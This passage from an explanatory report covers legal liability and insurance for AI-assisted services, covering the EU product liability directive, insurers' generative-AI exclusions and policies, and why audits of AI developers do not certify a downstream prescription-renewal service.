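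The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case when the evidence is inside someone else's software. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

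If the renewal had happened in an EU country that allowed such a service, the patient would argue that people are entitled to expect the software to detect a dangerous combination in a list it was given. She could ask for the log, and if the company had deleted it, the court could presume a defect. Her case would be weaker if the list was incomplete, since software that worked properly with the information it was given may not be defective. A manufacturer also has a defence if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

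The directive gives much less protection to the clients of engineers, lawyers and auditors. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of personal data files. A pupil hurt when the assembly hall's floor gave way might have a claim against the maker of defective design software, but the school could not use the directive to recover the cost of a stronger beam. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those of someone who lost a lawsuit because a model missed a precedent, or who invested relying on a bad audit.

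National negligence law covers much of what remains. Under it, courts decide whether a doctor should have overruled the software, whether a hospital was careless in choosing it, and whether a law firm must compensate its client for bad advice. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Proving that a hospital was at fault may therefore be much easier in one member state than in another, although patients in both have the same claim against the software's manufacturer.

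### What insurers exclude and cover

All these rules depend on someone having enough money to pay. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

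The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI, so it could leave a law firm without cover for an invented citation that a trainee copied from a chatbot. These exclusions are optional, and two firms that use the same model in the same way may have quite different protection, so a professional who signs AI-assisted work should check her policy before relying on it.

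Insurers fear correlated losses more than individual mistakes. If 1,000 clinics use the same software, they could all file claims over one fault, and the insurer's losses would resemble those from an earthquake more than those from unrelated car accidents.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay for legal claims if the system later performs worse than expected. This cover encourages measurement, because an insurer can't identify a decline without knowing how the system performed at the start.

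A policy that pays only when performance declines may not help a particular patient. Suppose an insurer expects a renewal service to be right 99 per cent of the time, and it is right 99.2 per cent of the time. The woman on simvastatin is among the other 0.8 per cent. The policy would not pay for her injury, because the service still performed as well as the insurer expected. The company would need malpractice insurance, which covers a harmful mistake even when the overall error rate is low. Doctronic and the maker of the diabetic eye test both report having such policies, so at least some insurers will sell them for narrow uses.

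A legislature can require insurance, but it can't make insurers offer it at a price a new company can afford. The automatic licence in Cicero's bill is a particular weakness because the public would depend for up to 90 days on an officer's sworn statement that the company had adequate cover.

### Why an audit of a developer does not certify its model

Laws on advanced AI increasingly require outside audits, as Illinois SB 315 does for AI developers. A hospital or design office might take a successful audit as evidence that the model is fit for its work. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes a June draft of the federal Great American AI Act, which would require developers to carry out plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. Third-party audits would examine whether developers complied with those plans.

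An auditor doing this job might ask whether the developer tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, restricted access to the model's internal settings and reported incidents. A developer could pass on every point even if its model missed the interaction between simvastatin and itraconazole in one case out of 50, because the auditor would have had no reason to test for it.

The audit also covers a different company and often a different product. A renewal service adds its own instructions, drug lists and connection to pharmacy records to a model that another company may have built. A fault in that connection, which the model's developer has never seen, could cause the software to miss the itraconazole. The service might also switch to another model next month.

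To certify the service, a tester would have to run the complete system on realistic renewal requests, including some with dangerous interactions, and compare its decisions with an independent judgement of what was safe. The trial of the diabetic eye test did this for images. An engineering board would need a different set of cases, such as floor plans with outdated room labels. A developer can't supply all of this through a general audit, because every sector has its own evidence about what went wrong.

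States may lose the power to require audits of developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One section would bar states from imposing their own audit, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That could affect the Illinois requirement, although an explanation published by one of the bill's sponsors says more protective state laws would survive. Utah's bill on large developers died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it.

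Developer audits can still help the people who check a particular service. An auditor could confirm that a developer announces changes to its models and keeps old versions available. A medical regulator would then know when to repeat its tests, and an investigator could rerun the simvastatin renewal on the version that made the mistake.
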